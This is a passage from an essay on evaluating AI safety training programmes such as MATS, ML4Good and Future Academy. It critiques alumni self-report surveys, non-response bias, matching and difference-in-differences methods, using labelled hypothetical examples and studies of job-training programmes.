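The best-known self-reports in AI safety come from a survey of people who attended the first four MATS programmes, between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. MATS received 72 replies in early to mid-2024, a response rate of 46%. The results cover an early period of a fellowship that now takes around 120 people at a time. In a 2026 comment on Thomas-Walters's audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that an updated impact analysis was under way.

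In the survey, 78% of respondents described their current work as AI alignment, with 49% working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems from causing harm even if their goals are wrong) and 29% doing alignment research independently.

MATS also reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is presumably a share of those who had published, because only 68% of the 72 respondents had published any alignment research. That would make it about 38 people out of 49, or 53% of all respondents.

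The two answers should not have been added together. "Probably" suggests odds better than even, while someone can honestly answer "possibly" if she thinks there was a one-in-ten chance that the paper would not exist. Suppose that a quarter of the people who answered "possibly" would not have produced their publication without MATS, and three quarters of those who answered "probably". If 8 of the 38 chose "probably" and 30 chose "possibly", we should expect about 13.5 publications that depended on MATS. If the split was the other way round, we should expect 24.5. The published figure would be 78% in both cases, but the share of publishing alumni who owed their publication to MATS would be 28% in the first case and 50% in the second.

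The 24% who said that MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month are not a separate group from the 78%. The percentages add up to 102%, so some people must have ticked more than one answer. MATS quotes one respondent who had organised two conferences and ticked three answers: that probably neither would have happened otherwise, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. Perhaps the answers referred to different conferences, but a form that lets people choose all three for one outcome does not separate conversion from acceleration.

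The survey question was also about publications, and the most common kind was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Many of the people who wrote these posts might have written others without MATS. An estimate of conversions has to be about careers. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, the Arb Research report by Holton and Yagudin mentioned earlier, used survey data and tracked participants to make such an estimate. It concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The camp is a different programme with a different intake, so its figure can't be applied to MATS, but it shows how much smaller an estimate can be when it is about careers.

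Founders' statements vary in the same way. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he co-founded, would not exist without the programme, which amounts to a claim of conversion. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organisation, said that something like its research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS had probably accelerated it by more than a year. Hoogland's answer is more useful to an evaluator because he separates whether the work would have happened from when it would have happened.

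MATS also asked alumni whether the programme had had a negative effect on any of the outcomes they had listed. Many said no, but two of the other answers described effects that would have been hard to find in the headline percentages. One person said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, which looks like a conversion into technical work, but they were unsure whether the change was for the better. Another found the experience slightly negative and said it had slowed their involvement in the field, which looks like partial deterrence. The question could still miss people whom the programme put off altogether, because it covered only outcomes that alumni had already reported.

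### What willingness to attend unpaid can show

MATS found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the survey's most significant finding, because people who want a research fellowship enough to do it unpaid are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway.

She is probably right that these people were unusually committed, since somebody with only a passing interest in the field would be unlikely to give up two or three months' income. But their willingness to attend unpaid only shows how much they valued MATS, and we need to know what they would have done if it had not existed.

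Two people could both say they would have attended MATS for free, even if the course changed only one of their careers. The first has savings and a mentor, would otherwise have spent the summer on the same research at home, and would have entered the field anyway. The second has tried for two years to enter the field without finding a supervisor, and would attend without pay because she sees MATS as her only chance. The course may well have caused her career change.

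Participants' answers also depend on their finances. In an earlier survey, 35% of MATS alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. When MATS asked some of those who had named low amounts why, they cited savings, other funding, jobs they could return to, and the free housing and food. A committed person with rent to pay might have had to refuse. MATS acknowledged that anyone for whom the stipend was too low would never have become an alumnus, so the survey could not have reached them.

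The 30% is about 22 of the 72 respondents. This is a good reason to doubt that nearly all of them were conversions, but it is not enough to tell how many were.

### What scholars expected to do that winter

A more direct approach is to ask participants what they would otherwise be doing. At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 scholars to complete a sentence about what they would most likely be doing if MATS did not exist. 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said independent alignment research with a mentor, 21% said working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% said taking classes.

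MATS told scholars to choose the category that best described their situation but reported the results as allowing several answers, so the percentages may overlap. If nobody gave both of the research answers, about 23 of the 63 expected to do alignment research that winter even without the program. The eight who expected to have a mentor included four undergraduates and three graduate students, so university supervisors may have been a realistic alternative for them.

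This question has two advantages over the 2024 alumni survey. MATS asked it before the scholars had done the programme, when they still remembered their alternatives and could not yet be grateful for the results. Scholars also had to name a specific alternative. One mentioned a research job at an AI lab but admitted that it might not have been realistic, and evaluators need to know about such doubts.

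But the answers cover only one winter. Someone who would have spent it in a software job might have entered alignment research the following summer, perhaps through the next MATS programme. The scholars who would not have been doing alignment research that winter may therefore include many who would have entered the field later anyway, as well as those who would never have entered it.

Kidd also suggests that the strongest applicants would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, because MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time job at a safety organisation. This is reasonable evidence that most of them did not have such a job waiting when they accepted, but it does not show that they would have failed to find one a year later. Kidd says the main goal of MATS is to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they are hired.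 For that goal, the most important thing to ask alumni is when they would have entered the field without MATS.

### The alumni who did not answer

All of the 2024 percentages describe only the 46% of surveyed MATS alumni who replied. The 72 replies imply that MATS surveyed about 157 alumni, so about 85 did not answer. Of the 72 who did, 56 (78%) were working on alignment.

Without any assumptions about the missing 85, the share of all alumni in alignment could be as low as 56 out of 157, or 36%, if none of them were in the field. It could be as high as 141 out of 157, or 90%, if all of them were. In general, if N people attended, R replied and K of those who replied were in the field, the true share lies between

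K / N and (K + N − R) / N

The distance between the two bounds is (N − R) / N, the share of people who did not reply. At MATS it was 54 percentage points. A survey of ten thousand alumni with the same response rate would have equally wide bounds. Only a higher response rate or information from another source can narrow them.

| Share of the 85 nonrespondents working on alignment | Share of all 157 alumni working on alignment |
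|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 39% (half the respondents' rate) | 57% |
| 78% (the same as respondents) | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

Both extremes are unlikely. The headline figure of 78% holds for all alumni only if nonrespondents did as well as respondents. People who had left the field had less reason to fill in a form about their alignment careers, so a figure somewhat below 78% seems more plausible.

People who reply late to a survey may resemble those who never reply, so any organiser can easily check for signs of non-response bias by comparing early and late replies. A correction to MATS's report gives a small example. MATS originally said that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful, and later reduced this to 1.4%, or one person. Of the four people it removed, two were outside the survey's scope and two had first completed the survey in September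 2024, too late for the statistics. So two of the three eligible alumni who gave that answer had replied late. MATS points out that several other alumni also replied late, and three people are far too few to show whether late repliers differ.

Finding the missing people would be more effective. MATS said in 2024 that it was separately researching where each of its alumni worked, since this is usually public. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* shows that an evaluator can find the current jobs of hundreds of former fellows on LinkedIn, though people who have left the field may be harder to find there too.

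Another method is to choose a few nonrespondents at random and try very hard to reach them. Suppose MATS had picked 20 of the 85 and reached all of them by phone, and 9 were working on alignment. Applying that 45% to all 85 would add about 38 people to the 56, making 60% of all alumni. With only 20 calls, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 48% to 73%, which is still less than half as wide as the original range. The choice must be random because the easiest people to reach would probably be those who had stayed in touch.

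### ML4Good's treatment of nonrespondents

ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps for people who want to work in AI safety. It wrote in a comment on the audit in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that the post had prompted it to publish an impact assessment it had previously used for a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment includes the survey's response rate and tries to extrapolate to people who did not respond. It also says it chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the cohorts ran.

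Extrapolating to nonrespondents is better practice than quoting a percentage of whoever replied, but the estimate still depends on what the organisers assume about the nonrespondents. Assuming that they do as well as respondents gives the same result as ignoring nonresponse, while assuming that none of them entered the field gives the lower bound. Readers need to know which assumption produced the estimate and how much it would change under another.

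ML4Good also tries to prevent nonresponse. Carolina Oliveira, who worked there at the time, told Gaspar in an interview that participants commit to completing surveys after the bootcamp, though they do not sign anything. Because each group has only about twenty people, a few extra replies narrow the bounds a lot. If 12 of 20 reply, the bounds are 40 percentage points apart, and if 17 reply, they are 15 points apart.

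Selection remains a problem even with a high response rate and a good extrapolation. For its European bootcamps, ML4Good (2026) sought applicants who had already taken a first step into AI safety, such as completing an introductory course, and who wanted to accelerate the next one. Oliveira said that interviewers cared more about candidates' plans and intentions than about their technical background. Many of these people would probably have taken another step anyway, so even complete data on where they ended up would need to be compared with a counterfactual. ML4Good acknowledges that it has no comparison group and hopes to add one for its next cohort.

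### Skills, contacts and credentials in the 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. The published analysis is unsigned, but it draws on MATS's admissions data and recommends keeping the survey for the next application round, so whoever wrote it was very probably working for MATS or closely with it. It is best read as an internal analysis.

Skill was the single benefit that MATS alumni named most often, with 32 mentions. MATS's conclusion that connections and résumé dominate holds only when résumé, connections and references are added together, for a total of 75 mentions.

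Even then, the 75 mentions could have come from as few as 30 people, if the same alumni tended to tick all three options, or as many as 75, if nobody ticked more than one. The low end is fewer than the 32 who named skill. The table gives only totals, so it doesn't show how many people were involved, but MATS could find out by counting the respondents who chose at least one of the three.

The number of categories also affects the result. The form had one main answer for skill and three for contacts and credentials. If it had divided skill into programming, experimental design and writing, skill might also have had the most mentions in total. The count doesn't measure importance either, since an alumna who names both skill and a reference may owe her job almost entirely to one of them.

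The 2024 survey supports the simpler reading. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them get through hiring rounds, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise. However, when asked about parts of the programme, 82% said their peers were a significant or the most valuable part, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Peers and mentors can provide both skills and contacts, so these answers do not show which mattered more. The two surveys suggest that participants think they gained a good deal of both, so an organiser would be unwise to cut teaching because of the 2025 analysis.

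MATS should also check how it coded the employment answers in the 2025 analysis before anyone relies on the figures. They cover 106 of the 123 respondents, in groups of 4 to 20. The analysis classifies 94% of the 18 people in the latest group as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a frontier lab. The categories can overlap, because frontier labs employ safety researchers, but it is hard to believe that all 18 worked at frontier labs. The commentary gives a lower and vaguer figure for safety organisations, 50–80% or more.

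The analysis describes the survey as evidence about the upper bound of MATS's impact, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. But participants can also overlook what a course did for them, for example if they never learn that a mentor's private recommendation got them an interview. The survey probably overstates MATS's impact overall, but it is not a strict upper bound.

### Comparing participants' judgements with experiments

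Researchers can test self-reports where an experiment has already measured a programme's effect. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox did this in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* for the American job-training scheme discussed earlier. An experiment had randomly assigned people either to receive access to the scheme or to join a control group. The economists compared the experiment's estimates of the scheme's effects with participants' survey answers about it.

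An experiment can't show the effect on any one person, but it can show whether some kinds of people benefited more than others. If participants were good judges of how much they benefited, the groups that benefited more would tend to give more favourable evaluations.

Smith and colleagues found no relationship between participants' evaluations of the programme and its estimated effects. The evaluations did vary with how much service people had received, how well they were doing afterwards and how much their situation had improved since before the programme, so participants seem to have judged it by things they could see. These are all poor substitutes for a counterfactual, because people often look for training when they are out of work, and many would have found jobs again without it.

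This should worry anyone who relies on alumni surveys from research courses. A selective fellowship would score highly on all three measures that seemed to influence the job trainees, even if it had changed nobody's career, because it provides weeks of intensive support, its alumni mostly do well, and many of them have changed jobs since they applied. The result suggests that s and f in the earlier formula may be close together, meaning that people credit a programme about as often whether or not it changed their outcome.

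The result does not prove that research fellows' judgements are worthless. Experimental estimates for particular groups are imprecise, which can hide a weak relationship. Job trainees may also have known less about their alternatives than a researcher who turned down a specific offer to attend a fellowship. But the same economists' book, *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), also examines two other American programmes that had been studied in experiments, the National Supported Work Demonstration and Connecticut's Jobs First. The economists describe the book as the first attempt to assess participants' evaluations in this way, although managers of training programmes had long relied on them because proper evaluations cost too much.

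Mueller, Gaus and Rech (2014) are more hopeful about what participants can estimate. Their method, counterfactual self-estimation, asks participants to rate their present situation and the situation they think they would be in without the programme. The evaluator then subtracts the second rating from the first. If a participant rates her knowledge of a subject at 7 out of 10 and thinks it would otherwise be 4, the estimated effect is 3 points. She makes both ratings at the same time, so she presumably uses the scale the same way for both. This avoids the shift in scale that affected some of ARENA's before-and-after ratings.

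The method is most credible when the programme is short and the outcome would hardly have changed without it. Someone who has just finished a two-day workshop on a statistical technique can probably judge what she would know without it, because that is roughly what she knew beforehand, which she only has to remember.

It is much harder for a participant to estimate what her career would have been three years later without the course, because that depends on jobs she never applied for, people she never met and how the field would have grown. The negative findings about job training are the better guide here, because that programme also tried to change people's outcomes in a labour market. Evaluators can reasonably rely on ARENA participants' estimates of what they learned in five weeks, but should be much more sceptical of alumni's estimates of whether they would have become researchers anyway.

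### Better questions before and after the course

Organisers can learn more from self-reports if they ask about specific facts and probabilities, both before and after the course. BlueDot Impact identified people who already worked on AI safety because it had kept their application forms.

| When to ask | Question | Use |
|---|---|---|
| With the application | What steps towards this field have you taken in the past year, and when? | Measures prior commitment |
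| With the application | If you do not get a place, what will your main activity probably be in six months? Choose one. | Identifies a specific alternative |
| With the application | If you do not get a place, how likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that your main work will be in this field in one year? In three years? | Records a forecast of the counterfactual |
| At six months and three years | What is your main work now, and when did you start it? | Measures the outcome |
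| At six months and three years | If this course had not run but all others had, how likely is it that your main work would be in this field today? | Allows a comparison with the original forecast |
| At six months and three years | If you would have entered the field anyway, when? | Separates acceleration from conversion |
| At six months and three years | What did the course change that led to your present work, and who else would know? | Gives the evaluator something to check |
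| At six months and three years | Did the course delay your entry into the field or put you off it? | Finds negative effects |

Applicants have a reason to appear committed, so organisers should ask about alternatives on a separate form, keep it from the admissions panel, and tell applicants that they will. They should ask every applicant before announcing decisions, so that the decisions can't influence the answers. The later survey should go to everyone who attended, including people who dropped out, and someone other than the organisers should read the named replies.

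Probabilities avoid the trouble with "possibly" and "probably", and they are easy to add up. If the 60 invented attendees had each forecast their chance of being in the field after three years without the course, an average of 70% would imply that 42 would have entered anyway. Since 45 were actually in the field, the estimated course effect would be 3 people. That is close to the true effect of 5, since 40 would in fact have entered anyway. But an average forecast of 60% would have given an estimate of 9. An error of ten percentage points in the average forecast changes the estimate by 6 people, which is more than the true effect.

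The organisers can check some of these forecasts. Every applicant estimates her chance of entering the field without a place on the course, and most applicants to a selective course do not get one. Three years later, the organisers can compare the rejected applicants' forecasts with how many of them entered the field. If only 40% of those who had given themselves a 60% chance did so, they were too optimistic, and the evaluator has some reason to lower the attendees' forecasts as well.

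She can't simply apply the same correction to everyone. Rejection may discourage people who would have carried on if the course had never existed, and weaker applicants may have overestimated their chances more than admitted applicants did. The check is useful only to the extent that the rejected applicants resemble the attendees in ability, experience and commitment.

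## Matching attendees with similar people who did not attend

Participants can only imagine how their careers would have gone without the course, but an evaluator can look at what happened to similar people who never took it. It is hard to find people who are similar in the ways that matter, because the most important of these is prior commitment, which public records seldom show.

### How matching works

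Suppose an evaluator wants to compare 100 attendees with people from a pool of several thousand graduates. She lists what she knows about everyone from before the course, such as their degree subject, grades, work experience and publications, and leaves out anything the course could have changed, such as a job taken afterwards. For each attendee, she finds a non-attendee with the same characteristics. She estimates the course's effect on attendees by averaging the difference in outcomes across the pairs.

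Exact matches soon run out. Ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 possible combinations, so many attendees would have no exact counterpart. The usual solution is the propensity score, which is the probability that a person with characteristics X attends:

e(X) = P(D = 1 | X)

The evaluator uses the data to estimate each person's probability of attending, called the propensity score, often with a logistic regression. She then pairs each attendee with a non-attendee who has a similar score. A physicist with excellent grades and a programmer with average grades might both score 0.2 and be paired despite their differences. Over many pairs, the matched attendees and non-attendees should still include similar shares of physicists and have similar average grades. She checks that they do, and revises the model if they don't.

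She could also keep all the non-attendees and weight each by e / (1 − e), where e is the person's score. Someone with a score of 0.5 gets a weight of 1 and someone with a score of 0.1 gets 0.11, so the people who most resemble attendees count most.

Both methods need two assumptions. One is overlap, which means that every attendee belongs to a group in which some people do not attend, so e(X) is below 1 for every attendee. If everyone in the data who had already published in the new field took the course, the evaluator has no similar non-attendees to compare them with. She has to drop them, and her estimate then applies only to the remaining attendees.

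Unconfoundedness means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, knowing who attended would not help predict who would have switched careers without the course. In symbols, Y₀ is independent of D given X. The evaluator can check overlap in her data but can't check unconfoundedness directly, because it concerns what attendees would have done without the course. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, call it a strong assumption and advise researchers to start by investigating how people came to receive the treatment. Attendees of a selective research course usually got in because they wanted to enter the field and persuaded a panel that they would.

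### A false effect of 28 points

In a hypothetical example, a course has no effect on anyone. Whether or not they attend, 80% of people who are already committed to the new field switch into it, as do 10% of other people. The evaluator knows everyone's grades but not their commitment, so she matches 100 attendees with 100 non-attendees who have the same grades. Eighty of the attendees are committed, compared with 40 of their matches.

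Attendees who switch: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%

Matches who switch: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%

She reports that the course raised the rate of switching by 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 41 points. Her two groups have identical grades, so the usual checks reveal no problem. With a thousand people in each group, the interval would narrow to about 24 to 32 points, which would make her more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

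If she could measure commitment perfectly, she would compare committed attendees with committed non-attendees, find that 80% of each group had switched, and correctly report no effect. An imperfect measure helps less. Suppose she matches on grades and on the results of a questionnaire that correctly classifies 80% of committed people and 80% of the others. The share of matches who are committed rises only from 40% to 54%, which leaves a false effect of 18 points. Even among people the questionnaire classifies as committed, 94% of the attendees really are, compared with 73% of the non-attendees.

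The error also depends on where the matches come from. Few graduates with good grades have considered working in a small field such as AI safety. If only 5% of the matches were committed, the false effect would be about 53 points. Drawing matches from people who have already shown some interest, such as subscribers to the field's newsletters, should reduce the error more than matching on more details about grades.

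### What a sensitivity analysis would report

The false effect in this example has a simple formula:

false effect = (share of attendees committed − share of matches committed) × (switching rate of committed people − switching rate of others)

Here it is (0.8 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.28. The evaluator doesn't know any of these four numbers, but she can use a sensitivity analysis to work out which combinations would explain her result. The table shows how many of her 28 points would remain under different assumptions about commitment.

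| How much more common commitment is among attendees | It raises switching by 20 points | It raises switching by 40 points | It raises switching by 70 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 26 | 24 | 21 |
| 20 points | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| 40 points | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 60 points | 16 | 4 | −14 |

She would report that an unmeasured characteristic could explain the whole result if it were 40 percentage points more common among attendees and raised the chance of switching by 70 percentage points. Readers must then judge whether such a characteristic is likely to exist. It would be surprising for most medical treatments, but it is close to what one would expect for a course that selects people for their commitment.

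Evaluators often compare the hidden characteristic with one they have measured to help readers judge how much it could matter, but this can mislead. Suppose high grades were 20 percentage points more common among attendees than in the original pool, and raised switching by 10 points. Ignoring grades would have added 2 points to the estimate. The evaluator could truthfully write that a hidden characteristic would have to matter fourteen times as much as grades to explain her result, even though commitment does matter that much in this example. The comparison is informative only if she has measured something close to commitment, such as whether people had already taken an introductory course.

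### Following both groups over time

If attendees differ from other people in some fixed way, an evaluator can try to remove the difference by measuring change. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed:

estimated effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

The two groups may start at different levels. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the course, the attendees' average would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's.

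The method often doesn't help when the outcome is a simple count of field switches. If nobody in either group worked in the field beforehand, both "before" rates are zero, and the invented course still appears to have an effect of (66 − 0) − (38 − 0) = 28 points. The evaluator needs an outcome that can vary before the course, such as the share of working time people spend on the new field.

An event study applies the same idea to several dates. The evaluator calculates the gap between the groups at each date and subtracts the gap at a reference date shortly before the course. If the trends were parallel, the estimates for the earlier dates should be close to zero.

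Prior commitment tends to break this assumption, because people gradually move towards a field before they take a course in it. They read papers in the evenings, then start a side project, then go part-time. In the invented figures below, the course again has no effect.

| Date | Attendees' time in the new field | Comparison group's time | Gap | Event-study estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months before | 4% | 4% | 0 | −10 |
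| 12 months before | 8% | 5% | 3 | −7 |
| 6 months before (reference) | 16% | 6% | 10 | 0 |
| 6 months after | 40% | 8% | 32 | 22 |
| 12 months after | 48% | 9% | 39 | 29 |

An evaluator who had only the figures for six months before and six months after the course would report an effect of 22 points. The estimates for earlier dates, −10 and −7, show that attendees were already pulling away from their matches. She might try to correct for this by extending the trend. The gap grew by 7 points in the half-year before the reference date, and at that pace it would have grown by another 14 by six months after the course. Subtracting 14 from 22 still leaves a false effect of 8 points, because the attendees' drift was speeding up.

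Even a flat trend before the course would not establish whether the course caused the career change. The physicist in the earlier example resigned before her course began, but a record of her paid work in the new field would start only after the course.

Economists found a related problem in studies of job training. Trainees' earnings often fall shortly before they enrol, because losing a job is a good reason to look for training. This drop is called Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978. Suppose a man who usually earns $20,000 loses his job, earns $12,000 that year, takes a useless training course and then returns to $20,000. If similar men earned $20,000 throughout, the difference-in-differences estimate of the course's effect is $8,000.

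The dip and the drift both make a course look better than it is, but they require opposite remedies. A dip is temporary, so someone evaluating job training can use an earlier baseline, when the man still earned $20,000, and correctly find no effect. With researchers who are drifting into a field, an earlier baseline makes the error worse. In the table, moving the baseline from 6 to 18 months before the course raises the false effect from 22 to 32 points.

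### LaLonde's test of these methods

To test such methods, researchers need a programme whose effect has already been measured in an experiment. The economist Robert LaLonde used the National Supported Work programme, which gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training in the 1970s. The organisers had randomly assigned about half of the people they studied to a control group. In the experiment, training raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

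In a 1986 paper, LaLonde kept the trainees but replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, as an evaluator without an experiment might have done. He then adjusted for the differences using the standard methods of the time. The estimates varied widely by method, and many were large and negative. The groups were very different to begin with. In 1975 the men in the experiment earned about $3,000 on average, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other.

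Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalyzed the data in 1999 with propensity scores. They used a subset of the male trainees whose 1974 earnings were also on record. Their estimates came close to the $1,794 effect the experiment had found for this group, and many researchers took this as a sign that better methods had solved the problem.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed this subset with nine adjustment methods, from ordinary regression to machine learning. They also repeated the analysis on trimmed samples, which left out people without good counterparts in the other group. Trimming changes who is in the sample, so it also changes the experimental estimate.

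| | First survey (Current Population Survey) | Second survey (Panel Study of Income Dynamics) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference without adjustment | −$8,497 | −$15,204 |
| Experimental result | $1,794 | $1,794 |
| Adjusted estimates | All positive, several near $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| Experimental result, trimmed sample | $1,911 | $306 |
| Adjusted estimates, trimmed sample | All around $1,911 | All negative |

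Adjustment removed most of a very large bias in both columns. With the first survey, the adjusted estimates were also right. With the second, trimming made the nine methods agree, but their estimates were wrongly negative, although too imprecise to differ significantly from $306. The modern methods also gave mostly negative estimates with LaLonde's original, larger sample of men. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right, since the data may lack information that they all need.

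An evaluator without an experiment can't tell whether her matched comparison is accurate, but a placebo test can reveal a problem. She runs the same analysis on an outcome that the programme could not have affected. Imbens and Xu used earnings in 1975, before the training took place. The experimental comparison correctly gave an effect near zero, but the comparisons using the two surveys gave large negative estimates, even after trimming. The first survey had seemed to work well, and Imbens and Xu suggest that its success may have given researchers false confidence.

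The test is limited because it leaves 1975 earnings out of the adjustment. The main analysis includes them and might be sound for that reason. If the analysis fails the test, the evaluator has no good grounds for trusting the result, though it may still be right.

Imbens and Xu also describe a dataset that passes a placebo test. It covers lottery players in Massachusetts, and researchers used it to study how the size of a prize affected winners' later earnings. They had six years of earnings from before the win, and luck largely determined the size of each prize. Evaluators of research courses rarely have either advantage. They may have no yearly record of how interested people were in a field, and selective courses don't admit people at random. Evaluators can still run a placebo test, for example by matching people on what they were doing two years before the course and checking whether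 attendees were already doing more in the field than their matches one year before it.

### Boot camps for doctoral students

The best-known comparison of this kind for research training covers short courses for people who had already chosen their field. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) followed 294 students who started life-science doctorates at 53 American institutions in autumn 2014. Forty-eight of them had taken a boot camp or a summer bridge programme just before or just after their first year. Boot camps typically last two days to two weeks, and bridge programmes four to eight weeks.

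The researchers used regression rather than matching, adjusting for gender and, in a second analysis, also for ethnicity, international status and undergraduate research experience. Like matching, this relies on unconfoundedness.

Their measures were much better than a satisfaction survey. Students submitted research proposals or reports that they had written alone, one from before the doctorate and one at the end of each of the first two years. Two biologists scored each one without knowing who had written it. The researchers also checked students' publications and surveyed the students about their confidence, advisers and sense of belonging to a research community.

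Of 115 comparisons, two showed statistically significant differences in the first analysis and four in the second, and all six favoured the students who had not attended. None remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. If the courses made no difference, chance would produce about six significant results in each analysis. Feldon and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of benefit.

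The Carpentries, which teaches researchers coding and data skills in two-day workshops, published a reply by Karen Word, *When Do Workshops Work?* She objected that the study pooled courses with different aims. If some of the 48 students had learned to write and others to analyse data, averaging their results could hide a real improvement in each skill. She also pointed out that these students went on to two years of doctoral training, which may have taught the same things to students who had not attended. A workshop may matter more to people who have no other way to learn.

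Both objections are reasonable, and the study's figures show how much the first one matters. Data analysis was the skill the courses covered most often, and 26 of the 48 participants had been taught it. If those 26 improved by 0.4 standard deviations, a respectable gain for a short course, and the other 22 did not improve at all, the average gain would be about 0.22. With groups of 48 and 246, a single comparison has little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting this. The study is good evidence against large, general benefits, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

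Word's evidence that the Carpentries' own workshops succeed is weaker than her criticism. In a follow-up survey with 530 responses, 77% said they were more confident with the tools they had been taught, and more of them used such tools daily than before. The survey had no comparison group, and people who sign up for a coding workshop are probably about to do more coding anyway. Word argues that self-report measures confidence and daily habits better than it measures skill. Even if she is right, accurate reports of a change would not show that the workshop caused it.

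Four contributors to the Carpentries' reply later co-wrote a more cautious paper, *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* (Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues, 2023). It describes the boot-camp study as the most extensive independent one to date and states that short courses may be much less effective than people commonly realise, but it does not claim that all short courses fail.

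For anyone interested in career changes, the choice of outcomes matters more than this dispute. Feldon and colleagues measured skills, productivity and socialisation among students already in the life sciences, but not whether anyone switched fields. Their result is a reason to doubt that a few weeks of teaching produce a large training effect. It is almost no evidence about whether a course leads people to switch fields, which can also happen through contacts and credentials.

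### Two comparison groups from effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many people in AI safety came to the field through it. The organisers of two effective altruism programmes have compared participants with people who did not take part. Both comparisons are small, and they are most instructive for how the organisers found the non-participants.

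James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024), who were on the organising committee for the 2023 EAGxAustralia conference, surveyed attendees shortly before the event and again six months later. They invited all of the roughly 300 successful applicants. To recruit a comparison group, they wrote to the conference mailing list, posted in Facebook groups, invited some people personally, and emailed people who had been accepted but had not attended. Those who had been accepted are the most promising comparison because they had shown the same commitment as attendees, but they would have been only a small part of the group.

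The two groups were quite different before the conference. Attendees had been to 5.7 of the movement's events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for the others, and knew 12.9 people in it well enough to ask a favour, compared with 4.9. They had also applied for grants and jobs in the movement much more recently. Attendees were already more committed, and a single survey after the conference would have made all of that difference look like an effect of the conference.

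Difference-in-differences removed these gaps. Over the next six months neither group changed much, and Fodor and Tidmarsh found no significant difference in the changes on 19 of their 20 numerical measures. The exception was donations, which rose by A$43 among attendees and fell by A$1,263 in the comparison group. The difference of A$1,306 was significant (p = 0.004), but the researchers doubted that the conference had caused it. Some Australians give once a year, just before the tax year ends in June, and only the first survey asked about a six-month period that included June. The comparison group contained more large donors, so its average would have fallen further even without the conference, which violates the method's assumption of parallel trends. When the researchers excluded the donors they suspected of giving annually, the difference shrank to A$341 and was no longer significant.

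The other results suggest that the conference did not make a typical attendee noticeably more engaged. They don't exclude large effects on a few people, which may be all that an organiser hopes for with career changes. Only 78 people answered both surveys, about half of them attendees, so if the conference transformed one attendee in ten, the sample would contain about four such people. If each of them rose by two points on the six-point scale for how recently they had applied for a job in the movement, the attendees' average would rise by 0.2 from a starting value of 2.4, or about 8%. On most measures, the researchers could rule out only effects above roughly 20%.

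The other comparison comes from Future Academy, a free six-month programme for students and people early in their careers that ran from October 2022 to April 2023. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* compares its 21 fellows with the 30 strongest applicants it had turned down. The organisers wanted newcomers, so they had rejected dozens of people for already being too involved in effective altruism. Leaving these people out of the 30 was sensible because they were the most likely to enter the field without the programme, and including them would have made it look worse than it was.

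The rest of the design was weaker. Only 14 of the 30 replied, even with a $20 gift card on offer. The organisers surveyed them only at the end, so nobody knows whether they started level with the fellows, and difference-in-differences is impossible. Staff then scored everyone's expected career contribution as 0, 1, 2 or 10. The staff had known the fellows for six months but judged the others from survey answers, and looked up only four of them on LinkedIn. They assumed the remaining ten were split equally between 0 and 1.

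On this measure, the fellows' total rose from 28 to 79. Impact Academy scaled the comparison group up from 14 people to 21 and put its total at 46.5, about 40% below the fellows' total. (Its description of the individual scores implies 43.5, but the difference is too small to matter.) Almost two thirds of the 46.5 comes from two people who scored 10 each, or 15 each after scaling. If staff had found two more such people among the other twelve, the total would have been about 75, and the fellows' apparent advantage would have nearly disappeared.

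Impact Academy acknowledges that its staff were biased and that the comparison was far from a randomised trial. The most useful question may be the simplest, whether people had changed their careers in ways that would do more good. At the end, 92% of fellows said they had, as did 71% of the rejected applicants who replied. The 21-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. Without the comparison group, the organisers would not have known that rejected applicants often reported such changes too.

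## Comparing admitted applicants with those who narrowly missed

Rejected applicants make a better comparison group than outsiders because they also wanted to enter the field. They had heard of the course, thought it worth applying for and could spare the time. A group of applicants should therefore contain far more committed people than a group of graduates with similar grades. In the matching example, raising the share of committed people in the comparison group from 5% to 40% cut the false effect from 53 points to 28.

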